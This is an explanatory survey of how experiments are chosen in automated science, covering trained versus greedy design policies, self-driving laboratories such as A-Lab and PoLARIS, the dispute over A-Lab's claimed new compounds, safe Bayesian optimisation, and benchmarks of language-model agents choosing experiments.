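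Herman and colleagues made a closer comparison of trained, greedy and fixed designs by using the same statistical model for all of them. They simulated screening experiments based on three published studies. Each run sets every factor high or low, and the aim is to find the few factors that affect the result. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of relevant factors found with the share of findings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. They trained each policy five times and tested each version on 100 simulated campaigns.

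The gains appeared mainly when runs were few relative to the number of factors. With 15 factors and four runs, the trained policy scored 0.16 and the greedy program 0.05. A simpler adaptive method that discards unpromising factors in groups did better than both, at 0.29. With ten or more runs, the trained, greedy and fixed designs were statistically indistinguishable. When Herman and colleagues held the number of runs at 16, the three were about equal with up to 16 factors. With 26 factors, the trained policy scored 0.49, the fixed design 0.45 and the greedy program 0.43.

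Herman and colleagues explain why enough runs remove the advantage. In their model, each result is the sum of the factors' effects and normally distributed noise. Once an experimenter knows which factors matter, the precision of her estimates depends on the settings she chooses, not on the results, so she could have chosen all the settings in advance. Responding to results helps only in finding out which factors matter, and a good fixed design can also do that with about as many runs as factors.

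Even here, some of the gain may have come from computation. With ten or more factors, the greedy program considered only a random sample of designs. At 26 factors there are 67 million combinations, so it may have missed better designs. Changing how the network summarised past results also raised the trained policy's score, from 0.276 to 0.326 in a test with ten factors and eight runs. This increase of 0.05 is almost as large as the policy's lead over the greedy program at 26 factors.

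The clearest evidence that lookahead helps comes from a search for pairs of factors that affect the result together. With six factors and 14 runs, the trained policy scored 0.55 at identifying these pairs, compared with 0.48 for the fixed design and 0.43 for the greedy program, even though the greedy program could check all 64 possible designs at every step. Herman and colleagues think the policy first finds the factors that matter, then uses later runs to test pairs among them. But this result came from one of 28 combinations of factor count and run count. The advantage disappeared by 24 runs, and there was no clear advantage with four or eight factors.

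### Finding as many positives as possible

A chemist may want to find as many active compounds as possible with a fixed number of tests, rather than gain as much information as possible. This problem is called active search. Each positive result adds to her total and also helps her decide what to test next.

Suppose she has ten tests and plenty of unrelated compounds, each with a 50% chance of being active. She also has a family of ten close relatives that are either all active, with a probability of 30%, or all inactive. A greedy program tests only unrelated compounds and finds five active ones on average. If she starts with one of the relatives and it is active, she can test the other nine and finish with ten. If it is inactive, she has nine tests left for unrelated compounds and finds 4.5 on average. Starting with the family is therefore worth

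0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15 active compounds.

With only two tests left, the same gamble is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95, while two unrelated compounds are worth 1. A good program has to explore while enough tests remain to use the results, then switch to the most promising candidates.

Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected number of positives on every problem. They also proposed a practical approximation, which scores each candidate as if all the remaining tests had to be chosen at once after its result is known. The score is the candidate's own chance of being positive plus the expected number of positives among those remaining tests, averaged over the candidate's two possible results. In the chemist's case, a member of the family scores 6.15 and an unrelated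 compound scores 5, so the method starts with the family.

The approximation accounts for the whole budget without working through every sequence of results. It leaves out what the program could learn from the later tests, so it can undervalue plans that need several exploratory steps. In replays of existing data on drugs, materials and scientific citations, Jiang and colleagues found more positives with this method than with rules that looked only one or two steps ahead.

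### Deciding whether to finish a sample

Making a perovskite solar cell involves depositing several layers, and the chemist can measure the cell's efficiency only when it is complete. Standard Bayesian optimisation treats the whole procedure as one experiment. In *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, Torresi and Friederich (2025) let the program decide after every stage whether to continue with the current sample, return to a half-finished one or start a new one.

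Torresi and Friederich's program has a separate Gaussian process for each stage, which takes the measurement from the previous stage as an input. To score an unfinished sample, the program looks ahead to the end of that sample by simulating the remaining stages and averaging the expected improvement in the final product. In the formula as they write it, though, the later settings are fixed before the intermediate results are known. The score leaves out the value of being able to change or abandon the sample later, and the value of what the program would learn from it about other samples.

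The method was compared with standard Bayesian optimisation and with a program that models the stages separately but always finishes every sample. The second comparison separates the benefit of a better model from that of being able to abandon a sample partway. On artificial two-stage problems with nine combinations of difficulty, each repeated 20 times, modelling the stages helped considerably and choosing stage by stage helped further. The advantage grew in a test where the second stage cost ten times as much as the first, because the program could reject poor samples before the second stage.

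Torresi and Friederich then ran four searches through existing data on molecules, repeating each 30 times. The first stage was a cheap calculation, and the second was a more expensive calculation or a laboratory measurement. In three of the searches, their stage-by-stage program reached the top 1% of molecules at half the cost of standard Bayesian optimisation. The fourth search was for molecules with low hydration energy, the change in energy when a molecule moves from gas into water. A program that modelled the stages but always finished each sample did worse than standard Bayesian optimisation in this search, while the stage-by-stage program did better than both. Its advantage depended on being able to stop after a simulation that cost a fiftieth as much as the measurement.

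The program usually worked better when it ignored cost differences between stages than when it divided each score by the cost. Torresi and Friederich suggest that ignoring these differences directed the search toward finding good samples instead of saving money in the short term. Their reported spread is one standard deviation across repeated searches.

None of the gains in this section come from a new laboratory experiment. The simulated campaigns are an even easier test than the replays, because the simulated results come from the same kind of model that the policy trained on.

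### Foresight without a search

A program that uses approximate dynamic programming still does a little planning in the laboratory, by simulating the next experiment and looking up the value of the belief that would follow. A trained policy network instead computes the next design directly from the history of past experiments in one calculation, without comparing alternatives or predicting what will happen next.

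Even so, Shen and Huan's vehicle moves towards the corner before the leak begins. Training favoured networks that did well over whole campaigns, so the resulting network's choices account for later experiments without a search. A Gittins index table works similarly. Checking whether a program searches through future experiments is therefore a poor test of whether it takes them into account.

Training also fixes the objective. Herman and colleagues' network is trained to choose runs that reveal which factors matter. A chemist who decides halfway through that she would rather maximise yield can't switch it to that objective, whereas a planner that searches during the campaign can use a new objective as soon as she enters it. The network also can't adopt a new objective by itself, because its weights don't change during the campaign and it keeps no record of earlier campaigns.

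The same is true of the assumptions used in training. Herman and colleagues trained a policy for problems in which about 20% of the factors matter, then tested it on others. It still beat the fixed design when 40% mattered, but did worse when half did, scoring 0.420 to the fixed design's 0.448. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu say that a large change in the prior requires retraining, and that their method does not deal with a wrong model. Retraining can be quick, since Herman and colleagues' screening policies took about ten to 45 minutes to train on a powerful graphics processor, but the policies for the motor and the bioreactor took hours on a supercomputer.

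## What does a self-driving laboratory decide for itself?

A simulated experiment immediately returns a result that a program can use. A real laboratory has to make a sample, measure it and interpret the measurement before its software can choose the next experiment. A self-driving laboratory does all this by itself but, as King notes, only within a defined experimental domain. People define that domain and usually make several other decisions as well.

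### One cycle in A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, later corrected) describes 17 days in which A-Lab tried to make 57 target compounds, including CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate.

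A-Lab begins by trying up to five recipes for each target compound. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures finds known compounds that resemble the target and suggests the starting powders that chemists used to make them. A second model predicts the temperature.

Machines weigh out the powders, mix them for nine minutes with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dry the slurry and hold it at full temperature for four hours in one of four furnaces. Robots then grind the cooled product and carry it to an X-ray diffractometer, which scans it for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so each crystalline substance in the sample adds its own set of peaks to the resulting pattern.

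Two programs analyze the pattern. The first is a neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. A-Lab runs it 100 times with half of its connections switched off at random, takes the most frequent answer, and measures confidence by the share of runs that agree. The second program uses Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of the proposed mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. This gives each substance's share of the sample by weight.

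If the target makes up more than half of the sample, A-Lab moves on. Otherwise an active-learning program called ARROWS³ takes over. It assumes that solids mostly react two at a time, works out which pairs reacted, and adds those reactions to a database it uses for every target. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, it learned to avoid two intermediate phosphates, because turning them into the target releases only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, and reactions that release so little energy tend to be slow. The program switched to starting powders that form a different intermediate, which releases 77 millielectronvolts per atom when it turns into the target, and the yield rose by about 70%.

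A-Lab also uses the database to skip experiments. If new powders form the same intermediates as a recipe that has already failed, A-Lab doesn't test them at higher temperatures. This rules out up to 80% of recipes when many of them share intermediates.

ARROWS³ starts by repeating a failed recipe at a temperature 300 degrees lower, to find out which intermediates form on the way. The run is useful mainly for informing later choices, a benefit that greedy programs miss. ARROWS³ performs it because its designers wrote it into the procedure, not because the program compared sequences of experiments.

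A-Lab made 30 of its 36 successful compounds with recipes based on the literature, so its feedback loop contributed less than the total suggests. That loop, ARROWS³, improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the earlier recipes had failed to produce at all.

Other laboratories follow the same cycle with different equipment. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes Ada, a platform for making thin films for solar cells. Ada mixes an ink, spreads it on a spinning surface, heats the film, photographs it, and measures how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. It uses these measurements to calculate a "pseudomobility", a stand-in for how easily charge moves through the film, then chooses the next film to make by Bayesian optimisation.

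PoLARIS, a platform at North Carolina State University, makes nanoplatelets, which are light-emitting crystals billionths of a metre thick. *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, the university's press release for a May 2026 paper, describes how each recipe runs in its own tiny droplet flowing through the equipment. Instruments measure the light from the product, and the software adjusts the ingredients, temperature and reaction time for the next recipe. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, while A-Lab averaged about 21 a day.

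### Who makes which decision

In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to use computers to control laboratory equipment for a discovery program. King, who led the later work on Adam and Eve, regards Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories and Adam as the ancestor of "AI scientists", which form and revise hypotheses as well as choose experiments. Adam stored its knowledge of yeast biology and its competing hypotheses as statements in logic, and revised the probability of each hypothesis after an experiment.

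| Decision | Adam | Eve | A-Lab | PoLARIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People: find out what yeast genes do | People: find promising drug compounds | People: make each target as more than half of a sample | People: make the brightest lead-free nanoplatelets |
| Search space | People encoded the biology, and the program formed hypotheses from it | People: a collection of compounds | People: 57 targets and the available powders | People: the ingredients and the settings to vary |
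| Next experiment | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Interpretation | Program | Program | Program, with people re-analysing poor fits | Program for brightness; people, with its help, for the explanation |
| Stopping point | No rule in King's history | No rule in King's history | Program, by a rule that people wrote | One 12-hour campaign; no rule in NC State's release |

All four systems choose the next experiment to meet an objective that people set. Adam had the most freedom in how it pursued its objective, because it could form hypotheses that nobody had listed for it. Even A-Lab's automatic stopping rule depends on a person's decision that half of a sample was enough.

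The search space can matter as much as the method of searching it. A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, and in 11 cases the reactions were too slow. Chemists usually deal with slow reactions by heating for longer or at a higher temperature, or by regrinding the powder partway through. The program could not choose any of these. When the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them further, they made two more targets. ARROWS³ could not have found those two solutions, however well it chose among recipes.

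Closed-loop systems are also biased towards chemistry that is easy to automate, according to Chemistry World. A-Lab used only starting powders that are stable in air. Szymanski and colleagues say this sometimes forced it to use routes with very stable intermediates, which then reacted too slowly.

### Acceleration and enhancement

Suppose a guided search finds a recipe with an 80% yield on its tenth run. A second search, which chooses its runs in some simpler way, takes 60 runs to match it and has reached only 64% by its own tenth run. The simpler way of choosing is called the reference strategy. Two numbers compare the searches:

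acceleration factor = runs the reference needs / runs the guided search needs = 60/10 = 6,

enhancement factor = best guided result / best reference result = 80/64 = 1.25.

The first applies to a chosen level of performance (here an 80% yield) and the second to a chosen number of runs (here ten).

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected such comparisons from 42 studies. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger when the program could vary more settings. Enhancement usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 40 to 80 experiments for a laboratory with four settings. After the peak, the guided search can improve little further, and the reference search slowly catches up.

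The enhancement factors are hard to compare. Most were between 1 and 2, and the material limits how high they can go. If the best possible yield is 90% and the median yield over all recipes is 60%, even a perfect first guess gives an enhancement of only 1.5 over a typical random one. Some studies instead counted how many good candidates each search had found, and by that definition the factor reached 23. The factor also depends on the units. If one coating survives 400 °C and another survives 200 °C, the factor is 2 in Celsius but 1.4 in kelvin (673/473). The acceleration factor is the same in both units.

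How much faster a self-driving laboratory is depends on the level of performance that someone picks as the target. BEAR, a laboratory that searches for tough structures, was compared with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. It was 18 times as fast at matching the best design on the grid, and 56 times as fast at matching the best design that BEAR itself had found.

### What the searches were faster than

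Random sampling is the most common reference strategy, partly because its progress is easy to predict. After n random runs, there is an even chance that the best result lies in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of all possible results. That is the top 7% after 10 runs and about the top 1% after 60, however many settings there are.

Random search is a weak baseline because it doesn't use its own results or anything chemists knew before they started. After a run fails completely at 120 °C, it is just as likely to try 121 °C next. Adesiji and colleagues call choice by human experts the state of the art outside self-driving laboratories, but few studies compare a program with experts, because experts are slow and differ from one another.

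In one study, 50 chemists and a Bayesian program each tried to find the best conditions for the same reaction, with yields taken from experiments that had already been run. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the program was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In another comparison, where only the temperature had to be set, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten.

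Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but that figure is the median of 33 comparisons, some of which were with grids, human experts or other algorithms. The median for the 19 comparisons between guided and random search is 5. They class only seven of the 33 as new physical experiments, and the rest replayed existing data or used computer models. The highest speedup, 100 times, comes from a simulation in which Ada's software took 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

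Some comparisons also leave out part of the work. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting nanocrystals, first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine settings. It then beat the best of them in four rounds of experiments chosen by its program. Its reported acceleration of 37.5 is 150 divided by four, but the 150 experiments had also trained the program. If they count towards the guided search, the acceleration disappears. Adesiji and colleagues note that studies often omit the experiments needed to set up a laboratory and find sensible limits for its settings, though this work can serve many later searches.

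NC State compares PoLARIS's 12 hours with the years people can take to find a handful of promising materials. The release reports no side-by-side test against experts or random choice, so it is better evidence of the equipment's speed than of the quality of the program's choices.

### Information per unit of cost

An acceleration factor counts every experiment as equal, whether it costs $20 or $2,000. It also gives no credit for a failed run that teaches the program where not to look. *Return on Experiment* (2026), a preprint, proposes to measure

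return on experiment = information gained / total cost.

Suppose a $20 run fails but halves the range in which a threshold could lie, which supplies one bit of information. A $200 run raises the best yield by a point but supplies only half a bit. By the usual measures, only the $200 run made progress, but the $20 run supplied 0.05 bits per dollar, twenty times the $200 run's 0.0025.

The proposal allows several definitions of information, including lower uncertainty in the program's predictions and better predictions of results it has not seen. Costs include time, reagents, environmental damage and computing. A laboratory can report the return separately for each kind of cost, or convert the costs to a single scale with stated weights. The preprint uses this ratio mainly to judge a laboratory's performance, whereas Peirce used a similar one to decide what to study next.

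A program could raise its score by becoming overconfident, as the technician's program did when it treated an untested part as certainly faulty. *Return on Experiment* therefore requires laboratories to report calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time. Testing predictions on unseen results gives some further protection, if the laboratory reads those results correctly.

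### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds. Work by hand brought the total to 43. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was a new material.

Their most common objection concerns the order of atoms in a crystal. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed work by hand, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement. Chemists have long known a family of oxides in which the two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered crystal should produce extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the sample's diffraction pattern had none. Its atomic spacing also matched that expected of the random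 mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The sample apparently contained the right elements in the right proportions but was a known material.

In other cases the two versions are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony gives nearly the same pattern as the disordered one. The disordered version is related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

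The original paper classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four faults in the analysis of 35 of them:

- For 24 compounds, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered material, and the data gave no evidence of order.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too badly to establish what the sample contained.
- For eight, the structure used in the fit was different from the predicted one.
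- Three were correctly identified, but other chemists had already reported them.

The one compound with none of these faults was CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose yield ARROWS³ had improved.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must first try to explain the data with known ones. A good fit to the target is weak evidence if a mixture of familiar compounds fits equally well. They also object to counting a sample as a success when barely half of it is the target, because chemists normally purify a new compound before describing it. Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't present their alternative fits as definitive.

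Gerbrand Ceder, the paper's senior author, replied with further evidence that the samples contained the right elements. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him as conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples" (XRD is X-ray diffraction). He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. Helix (2026) reports that the authors said they had meant novel compounds to be those missing from their databases, which were not exhaustive.

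In January 2026, the journal published a correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*. The team had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and independent reviewers had assessed the results. The team removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% in the original paper to 63% (36 out of 57). They also wrote that the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science".

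The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the two groups still disagree about what some of the samples are. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same composition and, apart from the disorder, the same crystal structure. A sample they count as a success can therefore be one that Leeman and colleagues identify as a material known for decades. The groups disagree more directly about samples in which the critics see only a mixture of other compounds, because the corrected paper maintains that the X-ray data cannot be fitted satisfactorily without the target. More X-ray analysis may not resolve those cases. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the composition of purer samples, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future platforms.

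A-Lab's objective was the share of the target that its own software detected in a sample. The loop worked by that measure, raising the yields of nine targets and stopping when the figure passed 50%. But if the software mistakes a known mixture for the target, the loop stops searching too early and records a success. The database that guides its work on other targets may also gain reactions that never happened. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose the error, because the same software would read the new pattern the same way. The researchers checked the results manually after the experiments, so their checks didn't influence what A-Lab chose to do.

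A better acquisition function or a longer planning horizon would not have helped either, because both would have relied on the same readings. The laboratory needed a second kind of measurement, or a person to inspect doubtful patterns before the program acted on them.

### Limits and hazards

A laboratory must also keep its program from choosing experiments that could break equipment or hurt someone. The simplest way is to remove them from the list. Before A-Lab started, Szymanski and colleagues excluded targets containing radioactive elements, mercury or arsenic, and classes of compounds that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides. Because A-Lab handles samples in open air, they also used calculations to exclude targets that might react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. This filter reduced 432 candidates to 146.

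The two kinds of filter give different protection. If nobody loads arsenic into the machine, no reaction can produce an arsenic compound, whatever else goes wrong. The check for reactions with air applies only to the intended target, but a failed synthesis may produce something else.

A fixed list works when people know in advance which experiments are dangerous. Often they know only the limit, such as the highest pressure a reactor can stand, and have to learn which settings stay below it. If exceeding the limit only wastes a run, the program can weigh the chance of that against the expected improvement in yield. Suppose one recipe has an expected improvement of 4 but a 50% chance of clogging the tube, and another has an expected improvement of 2.5 and a 10% chance. Multiplying each improvement by the chance that the tube stays clear gives 2 and 2.25, so the program chooses the second. This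 rule is unacceptable when the danger is an explosion, because a large enough improvement in yield could outweigh even a high risk.

Safe Bayesian optimisation instead forbids every experiment that the program can't yet show to be safe. Suppose the chemist's reactor must stay below 10 bar. The program uses one Gaussian process to predict yield and another to predict pressure, and it may choose a temperature only if

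predicted pressure + 2 × standard deviation ≤ 10 bar.

Before any runs, the pressure model predicts 8 bar with a standard deviation of 3 at every temperature. The upper bound is therefore always 14 bar, and the program can't choose any experiment. A person has to supply a first run that is known to be safe. The chemist knows from experience that 60 °C is safe, and she measures 4 bar there. If the pressure model uses the same correlation formula as her earlier yield model, exp(−d²/800) for temperatures d degrees apart, it now predicts 5.33 bar at 78 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.24. The upper bound is 9.8 bar, so the program may run an experiment at 78 °C, but not at 80 °C, where the upper bound is 10.3 bar.

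Suppose the yield model predicts the highest yield at 110 °C. A program that considers only expected improvement would choose the best temperature below 79 °C and might never go higher. Safe Bayesian optimisation therefore also gives weight to runs near the edge of the permitted range, because they can extend it. This provides a limited form of lookahead without a search. If a run at 78 °C gives 5.5 bar, the two readings together raise the limit to 91 °C, so the run may be worth doing even if its yield is poor.

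The margin of two standard deviations is a compromise between safety and speed. At the edge of the permitted range, a run has about a 2% chance of exceeding 10 bar even if the model is right. If the program made 20 such runs with independent errors, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once would be 37%. With a margin of three standard deviations, that chance would fall to about 3%, but after the first reading the program could try temperatures only up to 72 °C, and the search would take longer.

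The method can also miss good settings. If the pressure peaks above 10 bar at around 100 °C and then falls again, the program may never reach the safe temperatures beyond the peak, because it can extend the permitted range only through safe settings.

All of these probabilities depend on the assumption that pressure changes smoothly. If the chemist had put 3,200 in the correlation formula instead of 800, the single reading at 60 °C would have permitted temperatures up to 97 °C. If a compound suddenly starts to decompose at 85 °C and releases gas, readings from cooler runs may give no warning. A relief valve or an automatic shut-off still works, because it responds to the actual pressure. Chemistry World argues that when data point towards higher temperatures, a person should decide how to proceed safely. Asharq Al-Awsat, a newspaper that covered PoLARIS, describes a similar arrangement in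 which people specify in advance which experiments the system may run, which conditions must halt it and which decisions need a researcher's approval.

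## Can language-model agents choose experiments well?

A self-driving laboratory usually uses a formula to pick its next experiment from settings that people have listed. A language-model agent combines a language model (a program trained to predict text) with tools that let the model run code or order an experiment. It can work from a description in ordinary words and draw on whatever its training text contained about similar problems. The best recent agents choose experiments well on some tasks, but it is often hard to tell how much their choices depend on the experimental results and how much on facts learned in training.

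### Three roles

An agent may carry out a protocol, choose the next experiment for a question people have set, or choose the question itself. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that the agent can do another well.

*Labference* (2026) is a set of tests of how well laboratory robots follow protocols. In one task, the robot adds weights to a balance until it reads 200 g. If the reading is steady at 150 g, the robot should add another 50 g. If the robot drops a weight beside the pan, the reading doesn't change, and the robot has to try again. A GPT-driven system picked the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped things. It also took a long time to decide on each move. Models that turn camera images directly into movements sometimes transferred the wrong weight cleanly. The protocol determines the right weight at each step, so even a perfect score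 would not show that a system can design an experiment.

Some systems both program laboratory instruments and optimise experiments. *Labference* describes one of them, Coscientist, from 2023. Most tests of language models give the model a fixed question and assess how it chooses the next experiment.

### Letting the model propose experiments

In the simplest design, the language model reads the record of past experiments and names the next ones. BioDiscoveryAgent, which selects genes to switch off, works roughly like this:

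1. People write a prompt that describes the experiment and the effect they are looking for.
2. The model reflects on the results so far, writes a research plan and lists a batch of genes.
3. The laboratory tests those genes, and software adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model proposes another batch, until the budget runs out.

This loop doesn't calculate a posterior or an acquisition function, so the results can influence the next batch only through the text the model reads. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the results do influence it by shuffling the measurements among the genes after each round. The model still saw realistic numbers, but they no longer showed which genes mattered. A model that learns from results should then find fewer "hits" (genes with a strong effect).

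The researchers replayed five published datasets, each covering more than 18,000 genes, and let the models choose 128 genes in each of five rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 hits per dataset when given the true results and 54 when given shuffled ones. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, also did no worse on average with shuffled results.

Claude's choices were still much better than chance. In a dataset on the immune protein interleukin-2, a random selection of 640 genes would contain about 23 of the 654 hits, while Claude found 59. Since its performance didn't depend on the results, its advantage must have come from what it had learned in training.

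Gupta and colleagues also report that two standard methods, a linear bandit and a Gaussian process, consistently beat the language models, but they made that comparison with the small open models. Claude found more hits than either standard method in three of the five datasets. The Gaussian process was very uneven, with 148 hits on interleukin-2 but only 23 in another dataset, fewer than random choice would find. Surprisingly, the paper also gives identical Gaussian process scores for two different numerical descriptions of the genes. The study is therefore better evidence that these models ignored their results than that standard methods would have done better.

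Another way to judge an agent is to calculate how informative its experiments are. For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated environments, with tasks such as locating the source of a signal or predicting the numbers of predators and prey. Because they had written the underlying models, they could calculate each experiment's expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty it should bring. They compared the agent's choices with the best of 100 random designs. Of six language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o came closest to the best random designs.

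After ten experiments, models that knew the subject often predicted worse than models that saw only unlabelled numbers. Models sometimes began with too strong an assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept it after the data contradicted it. A model could also predict well while choosing less informative experiments, as Qwen-2.5-32B did in some environments.

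Two of the ten environments use a language model to play the human participants, so the agent may be learning that model's preferences instead of a scientific process. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which combines a language model with Bayesian experimental design, left those two out of its tests for this reason.

### Letting the model propose hypotheses

In a hybrid design, the language model supplies hypotheses and ordinary calculation ranks the experiments. One round of *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) goes as follows:

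1. A small language model generates many candidate hypotheses. Software groups them by form and asks for more until the mix of forms settles.
2. A larger model uses these to write a main hypothesis, several alternatives and a range of settings worth testing.
3. If confidence in the main hypothesis is low, a program calculates what each hypothesis predicts and chooses the experiment on which they disagree most. If confidence is high, it chooses one that will improve the fit of the main hypothesis.
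4. Fitting software adjusts the hypotheses to all the data so far.
5. The program repeats the fit on random resamples of the data and lowers its confidence if the answers vary. It saves a summary of the evidence for the next round.

Suppose a biochemist uses a program to choose experiments on an enzyme, and S is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on. One hypothesis is that the reaction rate levels off as S rises, following 10S/(1 + S). Another is that too much of the substance slows the enzyme, so the rate follows 10S/(1 + S + S²/10). At S = 1, the predicted rates are 5.0 and 4.8, which are hard to tell apart. At S = 100, they are 9.9 and 0.9, so the program runs that experiment.

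This rule looks only one experiment ahead. It is also cruder than expected information gain, because it compares predictions without accounting for how noisy each measurement would be. The tests used noiseless simulated measurements, so they don't show how much ignoring noise matters.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each method recovered the hidden law or network exactly. The physics tasks come from NewtonBench, an existing benchmark. The other two sets belong to ActiveSciBench, which was released with LLM-AutoSciLab.

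| Method | Physics laws | Enzyme laws | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model that can write code | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1% | 31.6% | not tested |
| *LLM-AutoSciLab* | 67.6% | 35.1% | 31.1% |

Predicting accurately was easier than finding the correct law. PySR, a program that searches for formulas that fit the data, predicted accurately in 75% of the physics tasks but recovered the true law in only 24%.

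The hybrid's overall lead on enzyme laws is small and depends on the difficulty of the task. On easy tasks, Bayesian experimental design recovered 78% of the laws and the hybrid 56%. On hard tasks, Bayesian design recovered none and the hybrid 43%. Bayesian design probably failed on the hard tasks because their laws were not on its fixed list of candidates. A language model can suggest candidates that nobody listed, although it may still miss the right one.

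When the researchers kept the hypotheses but removed the rule that uses them to select experiments, performance fell substantially on all three sets. The main language model in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the zeros for language models working alone are weak evidence about current models.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick the genes for the first three rounds of a ten-round search. A neural network trained on 1,349 earlier gene screens then takes over. The last stage of its training rewarded the network only for hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found, which pushed it to use the results.

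In replays of 20 more recent screens, the network and language models together found 28% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, and did better than either alone. This fits the idea that the biology language models recall helps most when there are few results, and that specialised training helps a program learn from results as they accumulate. In one example, the network's fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when it was given the earlier results and seven when it wasn't.

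A language model may add little when a good selection rule is already available. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model could adjust the predictive model, the rule for choosing measurements, or both. When it controlled only the rule, it scored 0.377 for recovering good candidates after 96 measurements, compared with 0.380 to 0.384 for fixed adaptive rules and 0.349 for random choice. Asking the language model once for a recommendation worked about as well as consulting it repeatedly as results came in.

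### What the newest models can do

Most of these tests used older models. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tested ten newer combinations of model and software on six searches based on published experiments. Five replay real measurements, including those of the oxygen catalysts that Rohr and colleagues used, and the sixth uses a simulator from the original study.

An agent orders a fixed number of experiments in each of three or four rounds. It then submits a program that ranks designs it was not allowed to test. To pass, the agent must have found enough good designs, and its program must rank the untested ones well enough.

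Only 51 of 180 attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, while the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. With so few attempts, the difference between the top two is little evidence that Astra is better. Astra passed every attempt in only three of the six searches.

Some agents found good designs but learned too little to rank the rest, while others ranked designs well but fell short in the search. In a search for better DNA-cutting enzymes, Claude Sonnet 5.5's ranking of untested enzymes was among the best, but one attempt failed because its good variants came from too few families. The task required at least 190 good variants from at least 175 families, and it found 195 from 142.

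Astra and Opus are unlikely to have passed so often by ignoring the results, because Wen and Liu set the pass marks so that each simple strategy that ignores results fails on at least 90% of the versions they tried. The agents could still have benefited from remembering the data, which are public. They could also search the web, although the software blocked known sources of the answers.

Remembered knowledge can be enough to find many of the best candidates. In one search for alloys with a particular magnetic property, choosing those closest to a composition known from the literature would have found 39 of the best 60. Wen and Liu therefore required good results in two separate regions to pass. Only five of the 30 attempts passed, and nine never reached the second region.

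A short strategy written by people, such as testing widely and then concentrating on the best candidates, passed all six searches. The pass marks were set so that it would pass, so this isn't a fair comparison. When the candidates were reordered in 12 versions of the oxygen catalyst search, the strategy passed only six. Its results still show that the tasks don't require an especially sophisticated plan.

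### Hiding or changing the subject

Hiding what an experiment is about can limit the role of remembered facts. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, using a real robot that mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match a target. The robot measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Claude Opus 5 saw only inputs called x and outputs called y, and could write code to analyse them. The table shows how many mixtures each method needed to match the target within measurement error.

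| Target | Claude Opus 5 | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | no match in 48 |

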